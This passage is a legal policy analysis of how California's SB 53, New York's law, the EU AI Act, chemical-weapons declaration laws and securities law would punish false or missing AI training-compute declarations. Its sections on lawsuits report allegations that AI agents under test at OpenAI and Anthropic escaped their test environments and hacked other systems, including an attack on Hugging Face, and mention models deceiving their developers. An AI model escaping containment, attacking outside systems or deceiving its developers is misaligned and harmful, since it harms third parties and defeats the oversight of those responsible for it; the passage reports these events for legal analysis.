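The filing duties that the penalty enforces are also similar. A large frontier developer must publish or transmit certain documents and report safety incidents, and it violates the law if it fails to do so or if a document does not comply. The penalty again does not apply to smaller developers. The law gives private parties no right to sue.

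Tripling the maximum penalty after a first violation should make a developer more careful once it has been caught, but section 1427 does not define a "subsequent" violation. If the term covers every violation after the first, a developer that made five false statements could owe up to $13 million in a single case. If it covers only violations after a court has imposed a penalty, the same developer would owe at most $5 million. The second reading would help a company that hides several misstatements and has them all discovered at once.

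The section also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or safety incident. Because this defence concerns harm, it would not obviously help a developer that blamed a cloud provider for a false figure. The false statement is itself the violation, and the state does not have to show that it harmed anyone.

### Notification and fines under the EU AI Act

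The EU AI Act comes closest to penalising a false compute declaration as such. Three of its articles work together.

Article 52 requires providers to notify the European Commission when a model's training reaches 10^25 operations. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model has met the threshold. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can on its own initiative classify the model as having systemic risk.

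Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and further information from the developer. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and must warn the developer about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer can have its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible for what they write.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that has intentionally or negligently broken the relevant rules, ignored a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

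Because Article 101 covers "incomplete" information, the Commission can impose a fine for a pure omission, such as leaving a data centre off a list it asked for, without showing that the omission made another statement misleading. The article also has no materiality test, so a trivial error could in principle lead to a fine. However, the Commission has to keep the amount proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

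Article 101 mentions incorrect information in the same sentence as requests under Article 91, so a developer could argue that this wording covers only its answers to requests, not a figure it gave in a notification. The Commission could instead use its general power to fine breaches of the act, on the ground that a notification with a false total lacks the information that Article 52 requires. But that argument is weak if the false total is itself above 10^25, because the notification still shows that the model has met the threshold. The Commission can avoid the dispute by formally requesting the total and the supporting logs from every developer that notifies it, since Article 101 would clearly cover any false answer.

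### The permit case under the three laws

Suppose all three laws are in force and the developer with the 1.0 × 10^26 permit has revenue well above $500 million. It declared a total of 0.9 × 10^26 in versions A and B, but its true total under the permit was 1.6 × 10^26.

| Version | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A: deliberate undercount | Penalty possible, but the state has to win two difficult arguments | Fine likely |
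| B: undercount in good faith | Penalty unlikely | Fine possible, because negligence is enough |
| C: nothing filed | No violation from silence about the run itself | Fine for failing to notify |

In California, the first problem with version A is that the main run took 0.9 × 10^26 operations, too few to make the model a frontier model under SB 53. Adding the data generation would bring the total to 1.3 × 10^26, and adding only the abandoned restart would bring it to 1.2 × 10^26, but the act mentions neither. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court to count at least one of them. The permit's counting rule would not settle the question, because it defines compute only for the permit.

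The Attorney General would then have to show that the declared total was a statement about catastrophic risk or its management. The best argument is that the cap exists to limit catastrophic risk, so a developer that claims to have stayed under it is describing how it manages that risk. A court might accept this, particularly if the developer had cited the permit as evidence of its caution. Even then, the maximum penalty for a single violation would be about 3% of the $34 million that the abandoned restart cost.

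Version B is weaker still. A developer that counted only its main run may have read SB 53 correctly while misreading the permit. If a court did count the other items, the good-faith exception might not protect the developer, but it could expect a modest penalty at worst. New York's clause would probably lead to the same results, though a repeat violation could bring a larger penalty.

In version C, SB 53 does not require the developer to announce that a run is taking place. If the model qualifies as a frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, and can be penalised if it does not. A developer that keeps the model for its own use owes only its framework and the quarterly summaries of internal risks, so a run could stay secret for some time without a missing document to reveal it.

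The EU's threshold is lower, and the main run alone is nine times above it, so the developer has to notify the Commission in all three versions. Even if the restart does not count, the declared figure is outside the Commission's margin for error. The error is intentional in version A and probably negligent in version B, since the developer in B could have read the Commission's guidelines on synthetic data.

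The size of the fine is less certain. The AI Act imposes the same duties at 0.9 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26, so the lie would not have gained the developer anything in Europe, and the Commission might treat it as a minor breach. Under a permit with a hard cap, the same lie would conceal a prohibited run, and lawmakers would need to set a fine that reflects this.

### Allegations against OpenAI under SB 53

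The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the act taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating the act by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

As Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, a nonprofit called the Midas Project made more detailed allegations in September, accusing OpenAI of at least three violations. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers for them.

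OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had tested the models under a different, older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said that the May document explains how its practices match specific legal requirements. That answer may work for the three dangers that have some counterpart in the Preparedness Framework, but it is less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework does not assess.

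The allegations concern a promise that OpenAI did not visibly keep, not a false figure. Anyone could check them by reading the framework and looking for the tiers in the published reports. A watchdog could not make that comparison with a confidential compute declaration, so the authority would have to do the checking.

### California's lawsuit uses older law

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and a Civil Code section on public nuisance (conduct that interferes with the rights of the community at large).

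SB 53 does not appear on the title page or among the claims listed in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong summary of the complaint. The UCL would have let Bonta cite a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice, but in Vinyas's summary the unlawful practice is the public nuisance. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* also describes the suit as an unfair competition case, not one under an AI statute.

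Much of the complaint nevertheless concerns misleading statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Both accusations resemble violations of SB 53.

The older laws have practical advantages. Under the UCL, Bonta does not have to prove how much compute OpenAI used for its experimental models, whereas SB 53 would require him to show that OpenAI's statements concerned models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If nobody dies or is injured, a loss of control generally counts only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

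The available remedies are also broader than those in SB 53's penalty clause, which provides only for money. Bonta is asking the court to make the defendants stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, surrender profits, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement, so the count could be high for OpenAI, which has a very large number of users.

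OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack, and to stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

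### Incomplete answers to an investigator

Part of the dispute is directly relevant to incomplete declarations. At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details about all the incidents it knew of.

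According to Bonta, OpenAI instead provided "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI maintains that it has been transparent and responsive to the Attorney General's office and that most of the cases it has identified were of low severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a summary of press reports.

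If Bonta is right, the answers were accurate but omitted most of what he had asked for. An American investigator who receives such answers usually has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company risks a serious penalty only if it then disobeys the court. In the EU, an incomplete answer to a request under Article 91 can itself lead to a fine. A permit authority would be better off with the EU's approach, because a developer that can delay for months without penalty may finish its training run before the authority learns what the run involves.

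Lawsuits are slow, while a training run of 10^26 operations can take about three months. A commenter on Vinyas's summary doubted that California's suit would move fast enough to have any effect unless Bonta asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial.

Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed parties whom he could identify later. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as five of the company's corporate entities. That suit concerns ChatGPT and public safety, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. State law therefore already lets a government try to hold an executive responsible for a company's statements, even though the penalty clauses in California's and New York's AI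 laws apply only to developers.

### Private suits and the EU's plans

Neither SB 53 nor New York's law lets private parties collect its penalties, but Californian plaintiffs have turned to the UCL instead. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under it, seeking a court order to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs can obtain such orders under the UCL, though not civil penalties, if they show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. That requirement may be the nonprofits' biggest obstacle.

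The nonprofits in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. For example, they quote Anthropic's statement to investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Frank disclosure therefore carries a legal risk, which a developer will weigh against the risk of a penalty for saying too little when it decides what to put in a public declaration. This is another reason to keep the full declaration confidential.

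Another nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would reportedly concern the safety of testing, not false compute figures, but they would probably involve requests for information under Article 91. That would give the Commission an early opportunity to fine a developer for an incomplete answer.

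### What a federal law could change

Congress could override much of the California and New York laws. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts, or displaces, it. For incident reports, SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services approve a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, which developers may then follow instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates SB 53, so the state can still penalize it.

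The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would prohibit developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they take part in a federal evaluation programme. Developers would have to provide information on request, including details of how they trained a model. Those that did not comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, so 30 days of non-compliance would cost at least 30 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

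The bill penalizes failure to take part or to provide information the government requests. To penalize a false compute total, the government would have to argue that a false answer does not provide the requested information. That argument is reasonable for version A but harder to make for version B, where the developer answered sincerely. In version C, the penalty would start only when the developer deployed the model, so a secret training run could go unpenalized, as it could under SB 53.

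## False declaration as a crime: laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention

The California, New York and EU laws punish misleading disclosures only with financial penalties, while laws on chemical weapons also allow prison sentences. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans the weapons but lets companies make and use many of the chemicals needed to produce them if they declare what they do. A moratorium that exempted some training runs would work in much the same way. The United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and New Zealand have each written the Convention's duties into national law. Of the four, only New Zealand sets the same maximum penalty for failing to file a declaration as for filing a false one.

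### How a company's figures reach The Hague

The Convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often produces Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Declaration duties also cover discrete organic chemicals, which include most carbon compounds. A plant that makes these is subject to checks only if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. These thresholds use tonnage, which is a crude measure of danger, like training compute, but one that a company can count.

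Companies report to a national authority, which compiles their figures into the country's declarations to the treaty's international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the system in Britain, where the authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. At least 60 or 90 days before each year begins, depending on the schedule, the UK must send the OPCW companies' forecasts of what they will do with scheduled chemicals. It must then send the actual totals within 90 days of the year's end. A permit for an exempted run would likewise need a forecast beforehand and a report of the actual figures afterwards.

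OPCW inspectors then visit a few of the declared sites. They made five routine inspections in the UK in 2025. Three were at plants producing discrete organic chemicals, a category in which 66 organisations had filed declarations. At one of these plants, the inspectors also used sampling and laboratory analysis. All five inspections ended without unresolved issues.

When a country's own declarations are in doubt, as Syria's were for years, the dispute is between governments. The OPCW cannot fine a company, so national law has to deal with companies. Article VII of the Convention requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to enforce this with penal law. That clearly covers making a nerve agent for use as a weapon, but it is less clear whether it covers a chemical firm's false annual report. The article sets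 no penalties for either, so states have chosen their own.

Reporting through a national authority is useful in practice because the government can prosecute a company that lies to it. If a moratorium treaty had developers report directly to an international agency, each state would probably also need to make lying to that agency a crime.

### Four laws side by side

The United States has the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles companies' declarations for the Commerce Department. Britain has the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. Singapore has the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000*, in an edition by its Law Revision Commission, and New Zealand has the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996*, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade administers.

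| Country | Maximum for not filing | Maximum for a false filing | State of mind | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Civil penalty of $9,624; for a crime, one year in prison, a fine, or both | Not named in the act; five years, a fine, or both under a general statute | Wilfulness for not filing; knowledge and wilfulness for a false filing | Individuals and companies; no special clause on officers for reporting offences |
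| United Kingdom | Fine, unlimited in the higher courts | Two years, an unlimited fine, or both | No reasonable excuse for not filing; knowledge for a false filing | Whoever received the notice, plus company officers who consented, connived or were neglectful |
| Singapore | Six months, S$6,000, or both | Two years, S$10,000, or both | No reasonable cause for not filing; knowledge or recklessness for a false filing | The person or company, plus officers who consented, connived or whose act or default led to the offence |
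| New Zealand | One year or NZ$100,000 | One year or NZ$100,000 | No reasonable excuse for not filing; knowledge or recklessness for a false filing | The person or company; no clause on officers |

Some of these fines would be negligible for a frontier developer. At $2 per chip per hour, $9,624 pays for less than 12 minutes of computing on 25,000 H100s.

### What the American act leaves out

Section 6745 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title makes it unlawful to wilfully fail or refuse to submit a required report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement* rules define "report" to include declarations and advance notifications. Congress capped the civil penalty at $5,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised the cap to $9,624, according to *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations. Someone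 who knowingly violates the section can also be imprisoned for up to a year.

The civil penalty is weak in two ways besides its size. It applies only to wilful violations, so a company that forgets to file owes nothing. It also doesn't grow the longer a report is missing. By contrast, a company that blocks an inspection commits a new violation every day, at up to $48,119 a day, and could owe over $1.4 million after 30 days. The government can, however, ask a court to order a company to file, which may matter more than the money.

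Section 6745 does not mention false reports. The government could argue that a company that sends in false figures has failed to submit a report "in accordance with" the regulations. It would rarely need this argument, because a general statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers lies to federal officials.

Section 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The statement does not have to be under oath, and it can be made on a form or in an interview. Courts apply the materiality test from Kungys. In United States v. Gaudin (1995), which concerned false statements on federal loan documents, the Supreme Court held that the jury, not the judge, must decide whether a statement was material. The Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that "wilfully" here means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A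 developer that misread the counting rules in good faith, as in version B, would therefore have a good defence.

In most cases, the maximum prison sentence is five years. A felony fine can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. For a developer that hid a prohibited run, twice the gain could be very large. But the prosecutor would have to put a dollar value on the extra computation and prove it to a jury, since the Supreme Court held in Southern Union v. United States (2012) that juries must find the facts that raise a maximum fine.

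Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", which could cover some half-truths that a ban on false statements would miss. In United States v. Safavian (2008), a federal appeals court overturned concealment convictions because the defendant, a government official, had no legal duty to volunteer the facts. A permit that expressly required its holder to declare restarts would create that duty. Prosecutors would still need to prove a trick or scheme, such as engineers relabelling training jobs as "debug" to keep them out of the total.

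The statute covers only federal matters. A developer that lied to California's Office of Emergency Services in a purely state filing would not normally violate it. Lying to a foreign or international body would not normally violate it either, unless the same figures also went to a federal agency.

### Notices, recklessness and company officers

Under section 22 of Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the Secretary of State can serve a notice requiring any person to supply information that the government needs for the Convention. Anyone who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, whether or not they meant to hide anything. Prison is possible only for a person who "knowingly makes a false or misleading statement" in their answer, which includes half-truths. The act does not mention omissions separately, but an answer that leaves out a required item might count as misleading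 or as a failure to comply with the notice.

People have to answer only after the government sends them a notice, so the government has to know whom to ask. Section 23 addresses this by allowing regulations that require people of a given description to come forward, with the same penalties for failing to do so or lying. An AI law built on notices would need a similar rule. Without one, a developer that trained in secret and never received a notice would have no duty to declare the training.

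Under section 31 of the act, a director, manager or similar officer is also guilty of a company's offence if they consented to it or connived at it, or if it is attributable to their neglect. A company is guilty of giving false answers only if it did so knowingly, but an officer can be guilty through neglect alone. If a compliance team knowingly sent in false figures and the company was guilty as a result, a director who should have been supervising the team could face up to two years in prison without having known about the lie. Outside Scotland, a prosecution for a reporting offence needs the consent of the Secretary of State.

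In almost identical words, the Singapore and New Zealand acts punish anyone who makes a statement or omits something in a required document, knowing that this makes the document false or misleading in a material particular, or being reckless about whether it does. This definition suits training compute better than the British or American one. It covers omitting the abandoned restart, with no need to debate what the remaining figures implied, and a manager who knew the job labels were unreliable but filed the total anyway. A developer in version B would avoid liability only if nobody in charge had seen the risk that the method was wrong.

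The two countries differ more on penalties. New Zealand's maximum fine is much larger, but its courts must choose between the fine and prison, while Singapore's can impose both. Section 28 of Singapore's act also makes officers liable if the company's offence is attributable to their "act or default". New Zealand has no such clause, so a prosecutor there would have to rely on the general law against helping or encouraging a crime. Singapore also lets its Director-General of Customs settle certain offences without a trial. If the government has listed a reporting offence as one that can be settled this way, a person reasonably suspected of it could pay up to S$5,000 to end the matter.

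### When filing nothing is the better bet

In version A of the permit case, the developer knowingly declared a false total, and in version C it filed nothing. If these four laws applied to the permit, the people responsible would face these maximum prison terms for the declaration alone:

| Law | Version A: false total | Version C: nothing filed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 years | 1 year |
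| United Kingdom | 2 years | None |
| Singapore | 2 years | 6 months |
| New Zealand | 1 year | 1 year |

Outside New Zealand, an executive who wanted to hide an overrun would be better off filing no declaration than a false one. The incentive is strongest under the British law, where a false declaration can lead to prison but a failure to declare leads only to a fine, which the company would probably pay. Under the American law, a failure to declare is also harder to prosecute, because the government would have to prove that it was wilful and would have no declaration to compare with the developer's logs.

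The incentive to declare truthfully depends on the chance of being caught as well as the maximum penalty. An authority that has issued a permit expects a declaration and will notice if none arrives, but it may accept a plausible false total without checking it. Suppose that the authority notices every missing declaration but catches only one false total in five, and that courts always impose the maximum sentence. Under Singapore's terms, an executive would then serve six months in prison for filing nothing but an average of just under five months for filing a false total, and so would have an incentive to lie rather than stay silent.

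By contrast, the authority isn't expecting anything from a developer that never applied for a permit and might discover its run only one time in 20, which lowers the average penalty for silence to about nine days. That figure assumes the maximum penalty, which courts rarely impose, and leaves out the other charges that a developer training without a permit would face. Even so, light penalties for silence do the most damage among developers the authority doesn't know about, which are the developers that would most worry a government enforcing a moratorium.

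There are decent reasons to punish a missing declaration less than a false one. Many people miss deadlines without meaning to deceive anyone, and a false figure can lead an authority to approve something it would have stopped. New Zealand sets the same maximum penalty for both and leaves judges to be lenient with a company that was merely late. But this means a person there can face a year in prison for a missing report without proof that they meant to conceal anything. Lawmakers who find that too harsh could keep a small no-fault penalty for lateness and create a separate crime of withholding a declaration to hide a breach, with the same maximum penalty as a false declaration.

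An AI law could remove the advantage more simply by following Singapore's licensing rules. Singapore's act forbids anyone to produce or use a Schedule 1 chemical except in accordance with the conditions of a licence, and the maximum prison term for breaking this rule is ten years. If an AI permit made a timely and complete declaration one of its conditions, a developer that filed nothing would be carrying out an unlicensed run and would face the penalty for that, not the lower one for missing paperwork. The same would be true of a developer that lied. Otherwise, a developer might risk a two-year sentence for lying to hide an offence that carries ten.

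### Compulsory declarations and self-incrimination

In version A, declaring the total honestly would have meant confessing that the run had exceeded the cap. If exceeding the cap is a crime, a duty to declare the total conflicts with the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to be forced to give evidence that could help convict oneself.

Under section 28 of New Zealand's act, nobody may refuse to give information on the ground that it might be incriminating, but prosecutors cannot use a self-incriminating statement against the person who made it, except on a charge of perjury. The government gets the information it needs for its declaration to the OPCW, and has to prove any other crime with other evidence. The section does not rule out evidence from elsewhere, so under a similar rule for AI training, a prosecutor could probably still use a data centre's logs to prove an admitted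 overrun.

The perjury exception in section 28 is too narrow, because it does not mention the separate offence of making a false declaration under section 15. A defendant charged with that offence could argue that the false document is inadmissible as evidence. The argument would probably fail, because a figure that hides a breach does not incriminate anyone on its face. A law on AI permits could rule out the argument by naming the false-declaration offence in its exception.

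In the United States, the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not companies, as the Supreme Court has held since Hale v. Henkel (1906). In Braswell v. United States (1988), the Court held that the president of a small company had to hand over its records even if they incriminated him personally, although the government could not tell the jury that he was the one who had produced them. A frontier developer could therefore not refuse to declare its compute on the ground that the total would reveal a crime, and its managers could not withhold the company's logs on the ground that the logs would incriminate them.

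The privilege against self-incrimination is a greater difficulty for certification, because an officer who signs a statement gives evidence personally. An officer who had helped to hide an overrun could have a real claim to the privilege. In United States v. Kordel (1970), the Supreme Court said that a company must appoint someone who can answer the government's questions without incriminating themselves. A permit law could avoid the problem in a similar way, by letting a developer replace a certifying officer who refuses to sign and treating the refusal as a reason to inspect.

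The American constitutional privilege against self-incrimination can protect individuals who fail to file a declaration, but not those who lie in one. In Marchetti v. United States (1968), the Supreme Court held that a gambler could not be convicted for failing to register for a gambling tax, because registering would have exposed him to prosecution. In United States v. Knox, a year later, the defendant had filed the gambling form but understated the number of people taking bets for him. Prosecutors charged him under section 1001, and the Court held that the privilege was no defence to making a false statement, even if it might have excused him from filing.

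European law gives companies a little more protection. In Orkem v. Commission (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission may demand facts and documents from a company but may not force it to admit a breach. By that reasoning, the Commission could use the AI Act to ask a developer how many operations a training run used, but should not ask it to confirm that it broke the law.

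### A nearly empty record of cases

No prosecution or fine for a false declaration has come to light under any of the four acts.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations* lists one case, an order of 24 March 2011 against GEOMET Technologies. The list doesn't include the violation or the penalty. The case was the only entry in both a 2013 copy of the list and a later version. The later version also listed violations of the rules on foreign boycotts up to May 2025, so the bureau had evidently kept updating the page. The list would not necessarily include prosecutions under section 1001, which the Justice Department brings.

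In Britain, neither the latest annual report to Parliament nor the Department of Energy & Climate Change's *Annual Report for 2009 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2010) mentions any prosecutions. Prosecutors have used other parts of the act. According to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, the Home Secretary, David Blunkett, told MPs that four people had been charged under section 2, which concerns the weapons themselves.

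We can't conclude that the threat of prison has kept everyone honest. Chemical companies usually have little reason to lie. The Convention doesn't cap how much of a Schedule 3 chemical a company may make for peaceful purposes, so an accurate declaration may lead to an inspection but won't shut the plant down. By contrast, an AI developer that admitted to exceeding a hard cap could lose the whole training run. National authorities may also settle most errors with a phone call, and a clever lie might never be detected.

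Some cases may never have been pursued. *IPE 16946*, a 2005 report by the Commerce Department's inspector general, found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no system for tracking certain cases that its treaty staff referred to its enforcement office. The cases involved exporters that had not followed the rules on end-use certificates, documents in which the buyer's government states what a chemical is for. The bureau may have fixed this since then, but a permit authority could easily repeat the mistake if the people who read declarations work separately from those who investigate them.

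### Criminal cases over AI chips

Criminal cases about false paperwork in AI computing concern where chips went and who bought them. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and enforcement depends partly on what sellers and shippers write on their forms.

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the department, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. That gain is far easier to calculate for a shipment of chips than for a hidden training run.

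In a related case, prosecutors alleged that buyers obtained Nvidia chips by falsely stating that the customers were in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand, they said, and the shipping documents allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts.

In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would end up using the equipment. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. The men allegedly lied to private companies, not to a government, but the maximum sentence for this kind of fraud is 20 years, ten times what Singapore allows for a false declaration about chemicals.

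In each of these cases, prosecutors relied on broad offences such as smuggling and fraud, which carry heavier penalties than most reporting crimes. They also had physical evidence. A chip found in the wrong country contradicts its export form, and investigators can trace the payments. When a developer declares a false compute total, the chips are still where it said they were, so proof would have to come from usage logs, electricity records or someone who worked on the training run.

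## Fraud on investors: when a false training declaration breaks securities law

American securities law requires companies to tell the truth to investors, not to governments. A false declaration to a government about AI training can still break that law if the same falsehood reaches people who buy the company's shares or bonds. The consequences can be far larger than under the frontier AI laws, because investors can sue for their losses and executives can face 20 years in prison. But a lie that investors never see, or that costs them nothing, may have few or no consequences under securities law.

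### How a lie to a regulator reaches investors

Boeing was accused of misleading both its regulator and its investors. In 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software in the 737 MAX, a model that had crashed twice. The SEC brought a separate case over what the company and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the public after the crashes, including Muilenburg's assurance that there had been no gap in the software's certification process. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle, without admitting the SEC's findings.

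A developer with a training permit could make the same mistake by publishing its false declaration or repeating the total in its annual report. More probably, it would just write that it had complied with its permit.

Even a warning can mislead investors if a company says "we could lose our permit if we exceeded the cap" when it has already exceeded it. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court let investors sue partly because Alphabet had described security failures as a risk after discovering a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network.

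If the declaration stays confidential and the developer tells investors nothing on the subject, its silence is probably a pure omission, which Rule 10b-5(b) does not cover.

### What investors must prove under Rule 10b-5

Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Price Inflation’ Theory* lists the six elements of a private claim, as the Supreme Court set them out in Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo (2005):

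1. The defendant made a material misstatement or misleading omission.
2. The defendant acted with scienter, a wrongful state of mind.
3. The misstatement was connected with a purchase or sale of securities.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The misstatement caused the loss.

In the permit case, investors might regard the cost of the abandoned restart as immaterial, but regard a serious chance that the developer would lose its permit or its best model because of the restart as material.

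Scienter means an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Hamilton (2007), in *Supreme Court Talks About Recklessness Being Tantamount to Scienter*, notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough. The federal appeals courts accept recklessness, but usually require an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the defendant knew of the danger of misleading people or the danger was too obvious to miss.

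Under a 1995 statute, investors' complaint must also support a "strong inference" of scienter. The Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fraud* explains that, under the Supreme Court's decision in Tellabs v. Makor (2007), this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors normally have to meet this standard before they can demand the company's internal documents, which is a serious problem if the evidence is in a developer's usage logs.

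The collapse of iLearningEngines, which sold AI-driven business software, illustrates the difficulty. In March 2026 a federal court dismissed a class action on behalf of investors over the company's reported revenue. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that defended the former chief executive, the court held that the investors had not adequately alleged misstatements, scienter (intent to deceive or recklessness) or a loss that the defendants had caused. Three weeks later, prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing the former chief executive and the former finance chief of inventing "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026). The charges are unproven. Unlike investors, prosecutors can use a grand jury to obtain records and testimony before they charge anyone.

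The third element, a connection with a trade, is usually easy to show for a public statement that investors are expected to read. It also limits private claims for damages to people who bought or sold the securities, under Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores (1975). A shareholder who kept their shares because of a false declaration has no claim, and neither does a rival developer that obeyed its permit.

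Few investors read every filing, so requiring each one to prove reliance would make most class actions impossible. In Basic v. Levinson, the Supreme Court let courts presume that investors who trade in an efficient market rely on the price, which reflects public information. A confidential declaration can't affect the price that way. In Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta (2008), two suppliers helped a cable company inflate its revenue through sham deals, and the Court held that investors had not relied on dealings they knew nothing about. By that reasoning, investors would have to sue over the developer's public statement and use the confidential declaration as evidence that the developer knew the statement was false.

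Dura made the last two elements harder to prove. As JURIST's *Securities fraud claims ruling [US SC]* (2005) reports, the Court held that investors cannot prove a loss just by showing that fraud had inflated the price when they bought. Suppose someone buys a share in the developer for $100, when the market would have paid only $90 had it known about the overrun. If they sell for $100 before anyone finds out, they have lost nothing. If the truth emerges and the price falls to $85, but $5 of the drop comes from a general fall in AI shares, they can claim the other $10. If such buyers hold 50 million shares, their claims come to $500 million, or 500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

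### When carelessness is enough

The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss when it sues. It must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but negligence is enough under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which covers people who obtain money through misstatements when they sell securities.

The SEC used that provision in August 2026 against a start-up that had planned a marketplace for AI models. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company and its founder raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, using revenue projections of up to $250 million and a nonexistent customer waiting list. The SEC alleged that they should have known the projections had no reasonable basis. Without admitting the allegation, the founder agreed to pay $50,000 of his gains, about $9,000 in interest and a $50,000 penalty, subject to court approval.

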